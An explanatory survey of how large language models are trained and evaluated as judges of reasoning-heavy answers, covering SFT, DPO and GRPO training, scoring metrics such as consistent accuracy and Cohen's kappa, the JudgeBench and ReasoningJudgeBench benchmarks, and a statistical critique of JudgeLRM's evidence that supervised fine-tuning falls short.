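# Language models as judges of complex reasoning, and the limits of training them by supervised fine-tuning

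## How a language model is made into a judge, and how judges are scored

An LLM judge is a large language model (a program that writes text one token, or word fragment, at a time) that grades, compares or checks the output of a model or a person. Developers use judges to rank chatbots, pick the best of several candidate answers, filter training data, and supply the score that another model is trained to increase. Judges are least reliable when quality depends on a chain of reasoning, as in a long calculation or a proof. Many developers have trained their judges by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which makes a model more likely to produce given target texts. *JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that SFT falls short on reasoning tasks and that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its own attempts, does better. It is less clear whether the problem is SFT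 itself or the target texts and the models that wrote them.

### What a judge reads and writes

Every judge needs a task and at least one response to it. In *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) divide the input into three parts: an evaluation protocol, the user's request, and one or two responses. The protocol specifies the kind of judgment and contains the rubric, a written list of criteria. Some developers also add a reference answer. Judges usually write a critique in ordinary language and then a verdict, though some write only the verdict. In pointwise judging, the judge sees one response and gives it a score or a yes/no verdict. In pairwise judging, it sees two and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie.

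The same response can deserve different verdicts under different rubrics. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a judge as a conditional policy, meaning a probability distribution over judgments given the material, the rubric or reference, and the mode of judging. Such a judge may write critiques that end in different verdicts when asked the same question several times, and reinforcement learning makes use of this variation.

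Before they used language models as judges, researchers often scored open-ended text by counting the words it shared with a reference answer. *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) gives an example in which this method scores an incomplete answer above a correct one. A question asks how many albums a band with two albums would have made if it had produced two more. One response is "4", and the other breaks off after "Rosslyn Mountain Boys produced". On ROUGE-1, a standard word-overlap score, the correct response gets 0.00 and the fragment gets 0.30, because the fragment repeats the reference's opening words.

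Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested a strong model as a judge in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Their MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from writing to mathematics. Six chatbots answered the questions. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, voted on pairs of answers, as did 58 people, mostly graduate students. With ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time on the first turn, and two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures drop to 66% and 63%. Random voting would give 50% agreement without ties and 33% with them. Using a model as the judge was attractive because a developer could rerun the evaluation after every change to a model, and the judge would write out reasons for a person to inspect. But the human votes record which answer people preferred, and that answer can still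 be wrong.

To use GPT-4 as a judge, people had to pay for each call and send their data to another company, which could change the model without notice. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) therefore trained their own judge, PandaLM, from LLaMA, a model whose weights they could run themselves. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 supplied the example judgments, and the team discarded those where its verdict changed with the order of the responses, which left about 300,000. For JudgeLM, Zhu and colleagues used judgments from GPT-4 and trained on 100,000 questions. JudgeLM matches GPT-4's verdicts more than 90% of the time, and its smallest version judges 5,000 pairs of responses in three minutes on eight processors. Zhu and colleagues compare the 90% with 82%, the highest agreement among people on MT-Bench. The comparison is a little misleading, because the first number measures how often JudgeLM agrees with the model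 it was trained to imitate, while the second measures how often independent people agree with each other.

### Ways to obtain a judge

The simplest way to make a judge is to give a general-purpose model a good prompt, which leaves its weights unchanged. *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for LLM judges, includes two such prompts. With the first, the model only states which response it prefers. With the second, it writes its own answer, analyzes both responses, and then gives a verdict.

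Among methods that do change them, SFT is the most widely used for judges, according to the survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Generation to Judgment*. For an input $x$ and a target text $y$ made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, SFT minimizes the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

in the notation of Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*. Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $D$ for the training set and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens that precede $y_t$ in the target. The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to each token of the target, given the target's own earlier tokens. What the model would have written if left to itself appears nowhere in the formula.

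In label-only SFT, the target is the verdict or score. Zhang and colleagues, for example, show a model a problem and a proposed solution, ask whether the answer is correct, and train it to produce the single token "Yes" or "No". If the right label is "No" and the model gives it a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61; at 0.8, the loss is 0.22. At test time, they use the probability of "Yes" as the score. A discriminative reward model, which judge experiments often include for comparison, outputs a number instead of text.

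Distilled SFT trains the judge to write a critique before its verdict, using examples written by another model, the teacher. Teachers make mistakes, so developers often sample critiques and keep those whose verdict matches a known label. If the samples come from the judge itself, the method is called rejection-sampling SFT. With only two possible verdicts, a worthless critique passes the label check half the time, and Zhang and colleagues found that many of the critiques that passed were poor. They got better results by showing the teacher a reference solution while it wrote and leaving that solution out when training the judge.

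The order of critique and verdict matters too. PandaLM writes its verdict first and its reasons afterwards, so the reasons cannot inform the verdict at the moment of judging. Training on them still helped. The 7-billion-parameter PandaLM matched human labels 59.26% of the time, against 47.25% for a version that had learned from win, tie or lose labels alone. The second figure is worse than it seems. By Wang and colleagues' own count, the second response wins in 472 of the 999 test pairs, so marking every pair as a win for the second response would also score 47.25%. The label-only judge had, by this measure, gained nothing over a constant answer. (The full version also learned to write reference responses, so the reasons may not deserve all the credit.)

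SFT shows a model texts to imitate and never a text to avoid. Direct preference optimization (DPO) supplies both. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it as a way to learn from preferences without reinforcement learning. For a judge, the preferred text $y_w$ is typically a judgment whose verdict matches the label, and the rejected text $y_l$ is one whose verdict does not. The loss for one such pair is

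$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\beta$ controls how far the trained model may drift from that copy. The loss falls as the preferred judgment gains probability relative to the rejected one.

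In the *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization* experiments, a 70-billion-parameter teacher wrote 20 judgments per input, and Wang and colleagues sorted them into correct and incorrect. They noticed that only a few tokens in a long critique determine the verdict, so most of the training signal goes to other words. To correct this, they added pairs containing only the verdict. They also added an SFT term because they considered the preferred judgments nearly good enough to copy.

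All of this training is off-policy: the model learns from text that some other source wrote, or that an earlier version of the model wrote before training began. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for solving mathematical problems, is on-policy. The model keeps writing new judgments as it trains, and learns from those. One step goes as follows. The judge writes a group of $G$ judgments for the same input. A program reads off each verdict and assigns a reward, in the simplest case 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it does not. Each judgment then receives an advantage, its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

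$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose a judge writes four judgments of one pair and earns rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5, and so is the standard deviation in the population form that Chen and colleagues use for JudgeLRM. The advantages are therefore +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training raises the probability of every token in the first two judgments and lowers it for every token in the other two. If only one of the four were right, its advantage would be about +1.73 and the others' about −0.58, so a rare success gets more weight. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from that input. A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero in that case. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) includes this constant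 in its account of GRPO with 1/0 rewards.

Earlier reinforcement-learning methods trained a second network to estimate how good an output was. GRPO instead compares each output with others for the same prompt, which saves the memory the second network would use (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). Updates are kept small by clipping, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set fraction of its old value, and by a penalty that discourages drift from a frozen reference model. In *J4R*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) set that fraction at 20% and sampled 32 judgments per pair.

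Judging suits this kind of training because a verdict has few possible values and a program can check it. The developer still needs labels but no longer needs critiques. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) made their own labels for open-ended requests. They had a model garble each request and answer the garbled version, then treated that answer as worse than an answer to the original. They tried a reward of 1 for each correct verdict, and also a stricter rule that gave the reward only if the judge was correct in both orders of the two answers. Both rewards depend only on verdicts, so a judgment that is correct by luck gets the same reward as a careful one. Filtered critiques have the same weakness.

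*DeepSeekMath* shows that these methods all change the weights in proportion to the gradient of some text's log-probability, multiplied by a coefficient. In SFT, the text comes from a fixed dataset and the coefficient is always 1. In GRPO, the text comes from the current model and the coefficient can be positive or negative. Comparing plain SFT with GRPO therefore can't by itself separate the effect of who wrote the text from the effect of training against wrong judgments. Developers can also combine these methods. Yang and colleagues trained FairJudge with SFT to follow rubrics, then with DPO to ignore the order, length and formatting of responses, and finally with GRPO to make its pointwise and pairwise verdicts agree.

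### How judges are scored

Accuracy is the share of a judge's verdicts that match a label, and its meaning depends on where the labels came from. A judge can look much better when the labels come from another model instead of from people. In one test by Wang, Xu and colleagues, GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with GPT-4's ratings but only 0.65 with human ratings of the same benchmark.

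Position bias is a further problem for pairwise accuracy, because a verdict may depend on which response comes first. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each MT-Bench question twice, and asked judges to compare the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent results 65% of the time, GPT-3.5 46% and Claude-v1 24%. Such similar answers are hard to compare, but a judge that can't tell which is better should at least call a tie.

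Consistent accuracy guards against this by counting a pair as correct only if the judge picks the better response in both orders. On balanced pairs, where the better response comes first half the time, a judge that always picks the first response has an accuracy of 50%. Its consistent accuracy is 0%, because swapping the responses always turns a right verdict into a wrong one. The table gives scores for imaginary judges that see every pair in both orders. Consistency is the share of pairs on which a judge picks the same response both times, whether or not it is the better one.

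| Judge | Accuracy | Consistent accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first response | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Flips a coin each time | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Knows the answer to 60% of pairs, picks the first response on the rest | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Always picks the worse response | 0% | 0% | 100% |

All three measures can be calculated from how often the judge is right twice ($a$), right once ($b$) and wrong twice ($c$). Accuracy is $a + b/2$, consistent accuracy is $a$, and consistency is $a + c$. For example, Xu and colleagues report a consistent accuracy of 49.1% and a consistency of 68.9% for CompassJudger-7B on JudgeBench. The judge was therefore wrong twice on 19.8% of pairs and right once on 31.1%, so its ordinary accuracy was about 65%. A reader who mistook the 49.1% for ordinary accuracy would wrongly conclude that the judge did no better than chance.

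This mistake is easy to make because papers mix the conventions. Whitehouse and colleagues list Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at 69.5% on the benchmark RewardBench and 32.3% on JudgeBench. The first score comes from judging each pair of answers in one order, where guessing yields 50%, and the second from judging each pair in both orders, where guessing yields 25%. On most of their pairwise benchmarks, Wang, Xu and colleagues ran both orders and reported the better run, which can only raise the score relative to the average of the two.

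Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance. If two raters agree on a share $p_o$ of items, and would agree on a share $p_e$ by chance given how often each uses each label, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters most when one label dominates. If 90% of the solutions in a test are correct, a judge that approves all of them has 90% accuracy but a kappa of 0. The human annotators of PandaLM's test set reached high average kappas of 0.85 to 0.88, but only after the team dropped the pairs on which annotators disagreed most. That cut the set from about 2,500 pairs to about 1,000, so these kappas apply to the easier cases.

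Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters, including raters who skipped some items. It equals $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. The analyst chooses how to measure disagreement, so on a seven-point scale, ratings of 6 and 7 can count as a much smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 7.

For numerical ratings, researchers often report Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. A constant offset doesn't affect it. If people give three answers 1, 2 and 3 points and a judge gives them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1, even though every score from the judge is two points too high. That may be harmless if the judge is used to rank answers, but it is a serious defect if the judge decides which answers pass.

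### When judging takes reasoning

A judging task is reasoning-heavy when the judge must redo or check several steps, each dependent on earlier ones, to reach the right verdict. For example, a judge must work through a derivation to notice that its fourth line does not follow from the third, whereas one reading is enough to notice that an essay ignores its topic.

How hard a question is to answer is only a rough guide to how hard its answers are to grade. JudgeBench assumes that if a strong model struggles to answer a question, judges will struggle to grade the answers. This seems a sensible rule of thumb, but it has clear exceptions. One MT-Bench question is to find an $x$ at which $4x^3 - 9x - 14$ equals zero. Finding a root takes some work, but checking the proposal $x = 2$ takes one substitution: 32 − 18 − 14 = 0. The difficulty of grading also depends on exactly what the response claims.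 If it says that 2 is the *only* real root, the judge has to factor the cubic into $(x - 2)(4x^2 + 8x + 7)$ and show that the quadratic has no real roots.

Zhang and colleagues discuss a grade-school problem about a man who cancels a 60-dollar cable package. He subscribes instead to Netflix for 10 dollars a month and to Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost 10 dollars each but are 20% off when bundled. The proposed solution prices the bundle at 8 dollars and concludes that he saves 42. The 
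explanation reads well and the arithmetic is correct, but 8 dollars is the discounted price of each service, so the bundle costs 16 dollars and he saves 34. A discriminative reward model gave this solution a 0.999 probability of being correct. A judge that Zhang and colleagues had trained to write out its checks worked through the price of the bundle and gave the solution an average probability of 0.0015 over many samples.

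Being able to solve a problem does not guarantee being able to grade answers to it. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, showing each pair in both orders, and it accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of the 20 trials. They describe elementary problems that GPT-4 solved when asked separately but misgraded because the displayed answers misled it. Telling it to solve the problem first cut the failures to 6, though it often copied the displayed mistake into its own working. When the researchers had GPT-4 solve the problem in a separate session and then showed it that solution as a reference, the failures fell to 3. Ten questions are too few to estimate the failure rates precisely, but the drop is large and the model's weights did not change, so at least part of the weakness was a failure to reason independently of the answers it was grading.

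## Tests on reasoning problems with known answers

Ten questions can reveal a weakness in a judge, but measuring it takes hundreds of responses that a program can check for correctness, including wrong ones that look right. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues built *JudgeBench* for this purpose. They took difficult questions with known answers, had GPT-4o answer each several times, and graded the answers automatically. They dropped every question that GPT-4o always got right or always got wrong, and for each remaining question they paired a correct response with an incorrect one.

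One model wrote both responses in each pair, so differences in style are of little use to a judge. Formatting could still have revealed which response was marked correct, because the grading program sometimes rejected a correct response over a small formatting error. Tan and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o-mini grade the responses too, and discarded those on which it disagreed with the program. The final set has 350 pairs: 154 on college-level general knowledge, 98 on reasoning puzzles, 56 on competition mathematics and 42 on programming. The score is consistent accuracy, except that a pair also counts as correct if the judge picks the right response in one order and declares a tie in the other.

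### Broader tests

Xu and colleagues thought 350 pairs from a few sources was too narrow a test. For *J4R* they used the same method to make ReasoningJudgeBench, which has 1,483 pairs in four splits: 598 on multi-hop reasoning (combining several facts or premises), 260 on mathematics, 300 on specialist subjects, and 325 on "everyday" reasoning about causes, common sense and language. GPT-4o wrote 20 responses to each question, with some help from GPT-4.1-mini in mathematics. Judges tend to favor long responses, so the team paired the correct and incorrect responses closest in length.

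One of the mathematics problems is to find the sum of all bases $b$ greater than 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. These numbers are $b + 7$ and $9b + 7$. If the second is $k$ times the first, then $b = 7(k-1)/(9-k)$. Both responses derive this formula and try values of $k$ one at a time. The incorrect response stops at $k = 7$, which gives $b = 21$, and answers 21. The correct response also tries $k = 8$, which gives $b = 49$, and answers 70. Every calculation in the incorrect response is right, so the judge has to notice that it left out $k = 8$.

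PPE Correctness, part of Preference Proxy Evaluations, has about 2,500 pairs from each of its sources, with responses from several weaker models, such as Llama-3-8B. Its standard version shows each pair in one order, so guessing yields 50%. In ProcessBench, the judge reads a mathematical solution divided into steps and must find the first wrong step or report that there is none. The score is the harmonic mean of the judge's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, so a judge that approves everything gets 0. In VerifyBench, the judge also sees a reference answer and only has to decide whether the response agrees with it.

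### Scores of prompted and fine-tuned judges

The strongest models of 2026 get more than 90% of JudgeBench right. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) reports 94.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93.1% for GPT-5.6, both with reasoning switched on. Subramanian averaged each judge's probabilities over the two orders of the responses and took one verdict from the average, so these are not consistent accuracies, and guessing would score 50%.

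Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges in March and April 2026, with one judgment per pair. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an accuracy of 96.4%, Claude Opus 4.6 95.6%, GPT-5.4 81.2% and GPT-4o 66.7%. These accuracies seem to leave out pairs that a judge called a tie. If the labels are evenly split, an accuracy of 96.4% implies a kappa of about 0.93, but Gemini's kappa is 0.84, slightly below Opus's 0.88.

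GPT-5.4's low score may be due to its settings. In Subramanian's test, GPT-5.6 fell from 93.1% to 84.4% when its reasoning was off. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort did best on Hard2Verify, a test of finding faulty steps. Its balanced F1, which gives equal weight to sound and faulty steps, was 83.9, compared with 73.7 for Opus 4.6 and 69.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro at the same effort setting. So even a model that nearly always picks the correct response from a JudgeBench pair can be much worse at finding where an argument goes wrong.

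Consistent accuracy figures are easier to find for slightly older models. Most of those below come from *J4R*. The figures for GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, come from *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025).

| Judge | Type | JudgeBench | ReasoningJudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | prompted, reasoning | 84.9% | 79.6% |
| o1 | prompted, reasoning | 83.7% | 73.1% |
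| o3-mini | prompted, reasoning | 76.3% | 65.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | prompted, reasoning | 74.9% | 58.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | prompted, reasoning | 70.3% | 58.3% |
| GPT-4o | prompted | 50.3% | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | prompted | 38.9% | 30.2% |
| CompassJudger-32B | SFT | 54.6% | 46.5% |
| CompassJudger-7B | SFT | 49.1% | 37.8% |
| Prometheus-2-8x7B | SFT | 38.6% | 26.0% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | SFT | 24.9% | 18.9% |

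Tan and colleagues compare JudgeBench scores with a baseline of 50%, which is too high for consistent accuracy. This measure counts a judge as correct only if it picks the better response in both orders, so coin flips score 25%. A judge that guesses would reach 50% only if it kept its choice when the order changed. GPT-4o scored 50.9% when asked for only a verdict, which is no better than guessing by the 50% baseline but well above the 25% expected from coin flips.

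Among the SFT judges in the table, CompassJudger-32B scores slightly above GPT-4o on both tests, while both versions of Prometheus score below GPT-4o and even the small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. All four SFT judges score well below the models that reason at length before answering. Those models are also newer and often larger, so the table cannot show how much of the gap is due to SFT.

Comparing an SFT judge with the model it was trained from is more informative, and Tan and colleagues made a few such comparisons. Two SFT judges from the company Skywork scored 53.4% and 57.4%, while the Llama models they started from scored 40.9% and 52.3% with a good prompt. Prometheus-2-7B also beat its starting model, Mistral-7B, which picked the first response in 624 of 700 judgments when asked only for a verdict. In these cases, at least, SFT produced a better judge of reasoning than prompting did.

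Some of the worst SFT scores have little to do with reasoning. PandaLM scored 13.1% and the smallest JudgeLM 25.1%, but both have context windows of only 2,048 tokens, so Tan and colleagues had to cut off the beginnings of long responses. PandaLM also declared a tie in 479 of its 700 judgments. About a third of the judgments from one version of Prometheus contained no readable verdict.

The models rank similarly on the other tests. On PPE Correctness, with each pair of responses shown in only one order, GPT-5 scores 87.0% and CompassJudger-32B scores 65.6%. On ProcessBench, GPT-5 scores 84.6 and GPT-4o scores 61.9. GPT-4o's score drops from 79.2 on grade-school problems to 51.4 on olympiad problems, while GPT-5's drops only from 91.4 to 80.6. The differences are smaller when the models have a reference answer to compare against. On VerifyBench, GPT-5 scores 96.1% and GPT-4o scores 93.2%,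 though on the harder version they score 90.5% and 72.6%.

### Consistency and guessing

Judges change their verdicts more often when the task is harder. Xu and colleagues compared 11 judges on JudgeBench and on three tests that need less reasoning, which cover safety and helpfulness, long-form answers, and summaries. The judges were much less consistent on JudgeBench. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern within one model, Qwen3-4B, on RewardBench. When the model did not reason first, it kept its verdict after the order of the two answers was swapped on 95% of ordinary chat pairs, 76% of reasoning pairs and 73% of difficult chat pairs.

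Xu and colleagues take inconsistency as a sign that a judge is guessing. This interpretation fits weak judges well. On ReasoningJudgeBench, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has a consistent accuracy of 24.3% and a consistency of 48.9%, so it was right twice on 24% of pairs, right once on 51% and wrong twice on 25%. Coin flips would give almost the same results, at 25%, 50% and 25%.

Guessing explains less of GPT-4o's failures. Its consistency is 73.5%, so it was right once on 26.5% of pairs, and it was wrong twice on 28%. If it had known the answer to some pairs and flipped a coin on the others, it would have been wrong twice half as often as it was right once, or on about 13% of pairs. The actual 28% is more than double that, so on many pairs GPT-4o seems to have found the incorrect response more convincing in both positions. o1 also made more consistent errors than guessing would explain, though the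 excess was smaller. It was right once on 12.5% of pairs and wrong twice on 14.4%. Showing a pair in both orders exposes guesses but not these consistent errors.

A judge's own confidence can help identify its guesses. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) studied Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no text. On 1,850 pairs of responses from RewardBench and JudgeBench, swapping the order of the responses changed Jev's verdict 95 times. Its confidence, averaged over both orders, was 90% or higher in only three of those cases.

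### Thinking before the verdict

Qwen3 models can answer directly or write out their reasoning first, so researchers can compare the two modes using the same weights. Jayarao and colleagues compared them in three small versions, showing each RewardBench pair in both orders and reporting ordinary accuracy. Each table cell gives the accuracy without thinking, then with thinking.

| Model | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
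|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 64.0% → 83.0% | 44.5% → 46.6% | 47.8% → 48.1% | 51.5% → 70.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 86.5% → 93.0% | 46.6% → 60.1% | 71.6% → 71.7% | 65.8% → 86.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.1% → 96.1% | 60.1% → 78.8% | 84.2% → 87.7% | 77.1% → 96.1% |

With thinking, all three models gained about 19 to 21 points on reasoning and very little on safety. For the 4B model, thinking took about 2.5 times as much computation on the reasoning pairs and raised consistency on them from 76% to 96%. Putting seven solved examples in the prompt instead took about eight times the original computation and raised the 4B model's average accuracy by 4.5 points, compared with 10.5 points for thinking.

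RewardBench's reasoning pairs are fairly easy, and some strong models may have seen them in training, but the gain also appears on JudgeBench. Subramanian found that the newer Qwen3.5-4B scored 65.6% there without thinking and 84.0% with it, although the second figure comes from showing the answers in only one order. More thinking also seems to help. In Tan and colleagues' tests, o3-mini's consistent accuracy rose from 70.6% at low reasoning effort to 76.6% at medium and 80.9% at high.

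GPT-4o, which has no such reasoning mode, gained less from writing more. Its consistent accuracy rose from 50.9% to 56.6% when Tan and colleagues had it write its own answer and an analysis before the verdict. Apparently, a model must be good at using what it writes for the extra writing to help much.

The benefit depends on the task too. Li and colleagues found Jev within about two points of GPT-6 on chat quality, on safety, and on whether supplied evidence supports an answer. On expert knowledge, code, mathematics and logic puzzles, Jev trailed by 7 to 28 points. Errors in the labels do not explain the gap. When people reviewed 69 disputed JudgeBench items without knowing which judge had given which verdict, they agreed with GPT-6 on 57 and with Jev on one. However, the two models differ in more than reasoning. Judges that write nothing have also improved quickly, and the best of the 14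 that Subramanian tested on JudgeBench scored 84.6%, about the same as GPT-5.6 with its reasoning off.

### Solving and judging

To test whether models find it easier to recognize a correct solution than to produce one, Tan and colleagues had four models try to solve the JudgeBench problems themselves. The table compares the share of problems each model solved with its consistent accuracy as a judge.

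| Model | Mathematics: solved / judged | Programming: solved / judged | All problems: solved / judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.9% / 75.0% | 73.8% / 59.5% | 54.6% / 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.7% / 66.1% | 88.1% / 64.3% | 64.6% / 64.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 67.9% / 69.6% | 66.7% / 50.0% | 57.7% / 56.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.5% / 64.3% | 64.3% / 26.2% | 40.3% / 47.1% |

(The original table gives Llama's solving score in mathematics as 63.27%, but no whole number of correct answers out of 56 produces that percentage. It is 62 out of 98, the number of reasoning puzzles, so the two columns have evidently changed places.)

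Models that solved more problems overall also judged better, and three of the four had similar overall scores on the two tasks. Every model scored higher at judging than at solving in mathematics but lower in programming, where Gemini's gap was 38 points. Judging may be harder in programming because a wrong program can look reasonable and fail on only one unusual input.

Four models are too few to establish a general rule, and the totals do not show whether the problems a judge misgrades are the ones it cannot solve. But the programming results agree with what Zheng and colleagues saw in GPT-4, which misgraded answers to problems it could solve.

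### Limits of the labels and the pairs

JudgeBench and ReasoningJudgeBench use outcome labels, which depend only on the final answer. A response that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning counts as correct, and a judge that rejects it for its reasoning is marked wrong. This is most likely when a question has few possible answers, because lucky guesses are then more common. ProcessBench avoids much of the problem by testing individual steps.

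Even the final answer is sometimes open to argument. In one everyday-reasoning item, two friends are traveling in Europe. One proposes going to London to visit his uncle, and "he" has not seen his family for a while. According to the label, it is unclear whether "he" is the friend or the uncle. The response marked as wrong says that "he" is one of the friends, which many readers would accept. Labels like this may partly explain why o1 gets only 58.2% on the everyday split but 90.4% on mathematics.

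JudgeBench is also small. With 350 pairs, a score near 50% has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 350}$, or about 2.7 points. For the 42 programming pairs, the standard error is 7.7 points. The scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 at the top differ by about six pairs. On ReasoningJudgeBench, the standard error near 50% is about 1.3 points.

The choice of prompt and software can change a judge's score by more than sampling error does. Prometheus-2-7B scored 34.9% when Tan and colleagues tested it and 24.9% when Xu and colleagues did. Xu and colleagues also got 34.4% for CompassJudger-7B with JudgeBench's scripts and 45.7% with their own code. A difference of a few points between scores from separate papers is therefore very weak evidence that one judge is better than another.

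The pairs contain the mistakes of GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Tan and colleagues made another 270 pairs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose score as a judge fell from 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs to 44.8% on its own. The drop is partly by design, because the method keeps only questions that the writing model sometimes gets wrong. But Claude's pairs are also harder for other judges. The four models without written reasoning that Subramanian tried on both sets scored 81–85% on GPT-4o's pairs and 74–78% on Claude's.

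The choice of model to write the test can also favor some judges over others. *RankJudge* (2026) ranks 21 judges on artificial conversations. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the conversations, it rose from 11th to third as a judge and GPT-5.5 fell from second to seventh, while the other 19 judges hardly changed rank. High scores on GPT-4o's errors are therefore weak evidence that a judge would catch the errors of the models developers now want to grade.

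## The observed link between reasoning demand and weak gains from supervised fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a judge on the JudgeLM training set, then measured how much it improved on five kinds of questions. It tended to improve less on the kinds that more often require reasoning. They took this as evidence that SFT falls short on reasoning tasks, so they trained JudgeLRM, a family of judges, by reinforcement learning instead.

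### Five kinds of questions

The questions come from PandaLM's human-labeled test set. Each question is labeled with the app that inspired it, such as Gmail or Netflix, and Chen and colleagues grouped the apps into five categories. They had GPT-4 rate, from 1 to 10, how much reasoning it takes to judge each pair, and counted pairs rated 5 or higher as needing reasoning.

Each judge's score is the average of its F1 scores for three verdicts (first response better, second response better, or tie). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For a given verdict, precision is the share of the judge's uses of it that are correct, and recall is the share of pairs deserving it that receive it. The last two columns of the table show the change in F1 from the untrained model.

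| Category | Pairs | Need reasoning | F1 before training | Gain from SFT | Gain from reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 105 | 6.7% | 59.7 | +15.2 | +15.2 |
| Social and professional | 104 | 11.5% | 50.1 | +8.4 | +10.1 |
| Search | 108 | 18.5% | 44.1 | +14.1 | +16.4 |
| Daily life | 190 | 24.2% | 57.2 | +3.6 | +7.9 |
| Entertainment | 195 | 28.7% | 57.0 | +5.6 | +10.1 |

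The best-fit line for the SFT gains has a slope of −0.41, so a category whose share of reasoning pairs is 10 points higher gains about 4 points less. That share accounts for about half of the variation in the gains ($R^2 = 0.53$). Differences in room for improvement do not explain the pattern, since the office category had the highest score before training and still gained the most.

### How much five points can show

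Chen and colleagues give no significance test for the slope, but their $R^2$ is enough to calculate one. With $n = 5$ categories there are three degrees of freedom, and

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{R^2\,(n-2)}{1-R^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.53 \times 3}{0.47}} \approx 1.84$$

The two-sided p-value is about 0.16. If reasoning were unrelated to the gains, five points would still show a trend at least this strong, in either direction, about one time in six. To pass the usual 5% threshold, $R^2$ would have to be at least 0.77. The trend also depends heavily on the office category. Without it, the slope shrinks to −0.31 and $R^2$ falls to 0.26.

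Each data point is also noisy. Only about 10% of the test pairs are ties, but they count for a third of the F1 score. In a category of 105 pairs, how a model judges roughly ten ties can move the score by several points.

Most pairs in every category need no reasoning. By GPT-4's ratings, only 141 of the 702 pairs need it, and the highest share in any category is 29%, in entertainment. The fitted line reaches zero gain at a share of about 41% and predicts a loss of 24 points at 100%, but no category has a share above 29% to support either number. Category averages also don't show which pairs held the gains back. SFT may have helped less in entertainment because of the pairs that need no reasoning. A better test would compare the gain on the 141 pairs that need reasoning with the gain on the other 561.

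The reasoning ratings also have problems, although they agree well with human opinion (kappa was 0.82 on 100 pairs that people also labeled). One of the two examples that Chen and colleagues print contains an error. The task is to solve $x^3 - 4x^2 + 6x - 24 = 0$, and the two responses are $x = 2$ and $x = 0$. GPT-4 gave the pair a reasoning rating of 3, explaining that a judge only has to substitute the values, but in the same explanation it wrongly said that $x = 2$ is correct. Substituting 2 gives 8 − 16 + 12 − 24 = −20. The only real root is 4, so both responses are wrong, and all three human annotators called the pair a tie.

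The other example, which GPT-4 rated 7, asks for study notes on the history of the United States. One response repeats a few vague sentences, and the other lists dated events. A reader can see almost immediately which is better, so the ratings seem to measure something other than how many dependent steps a judge has to check.

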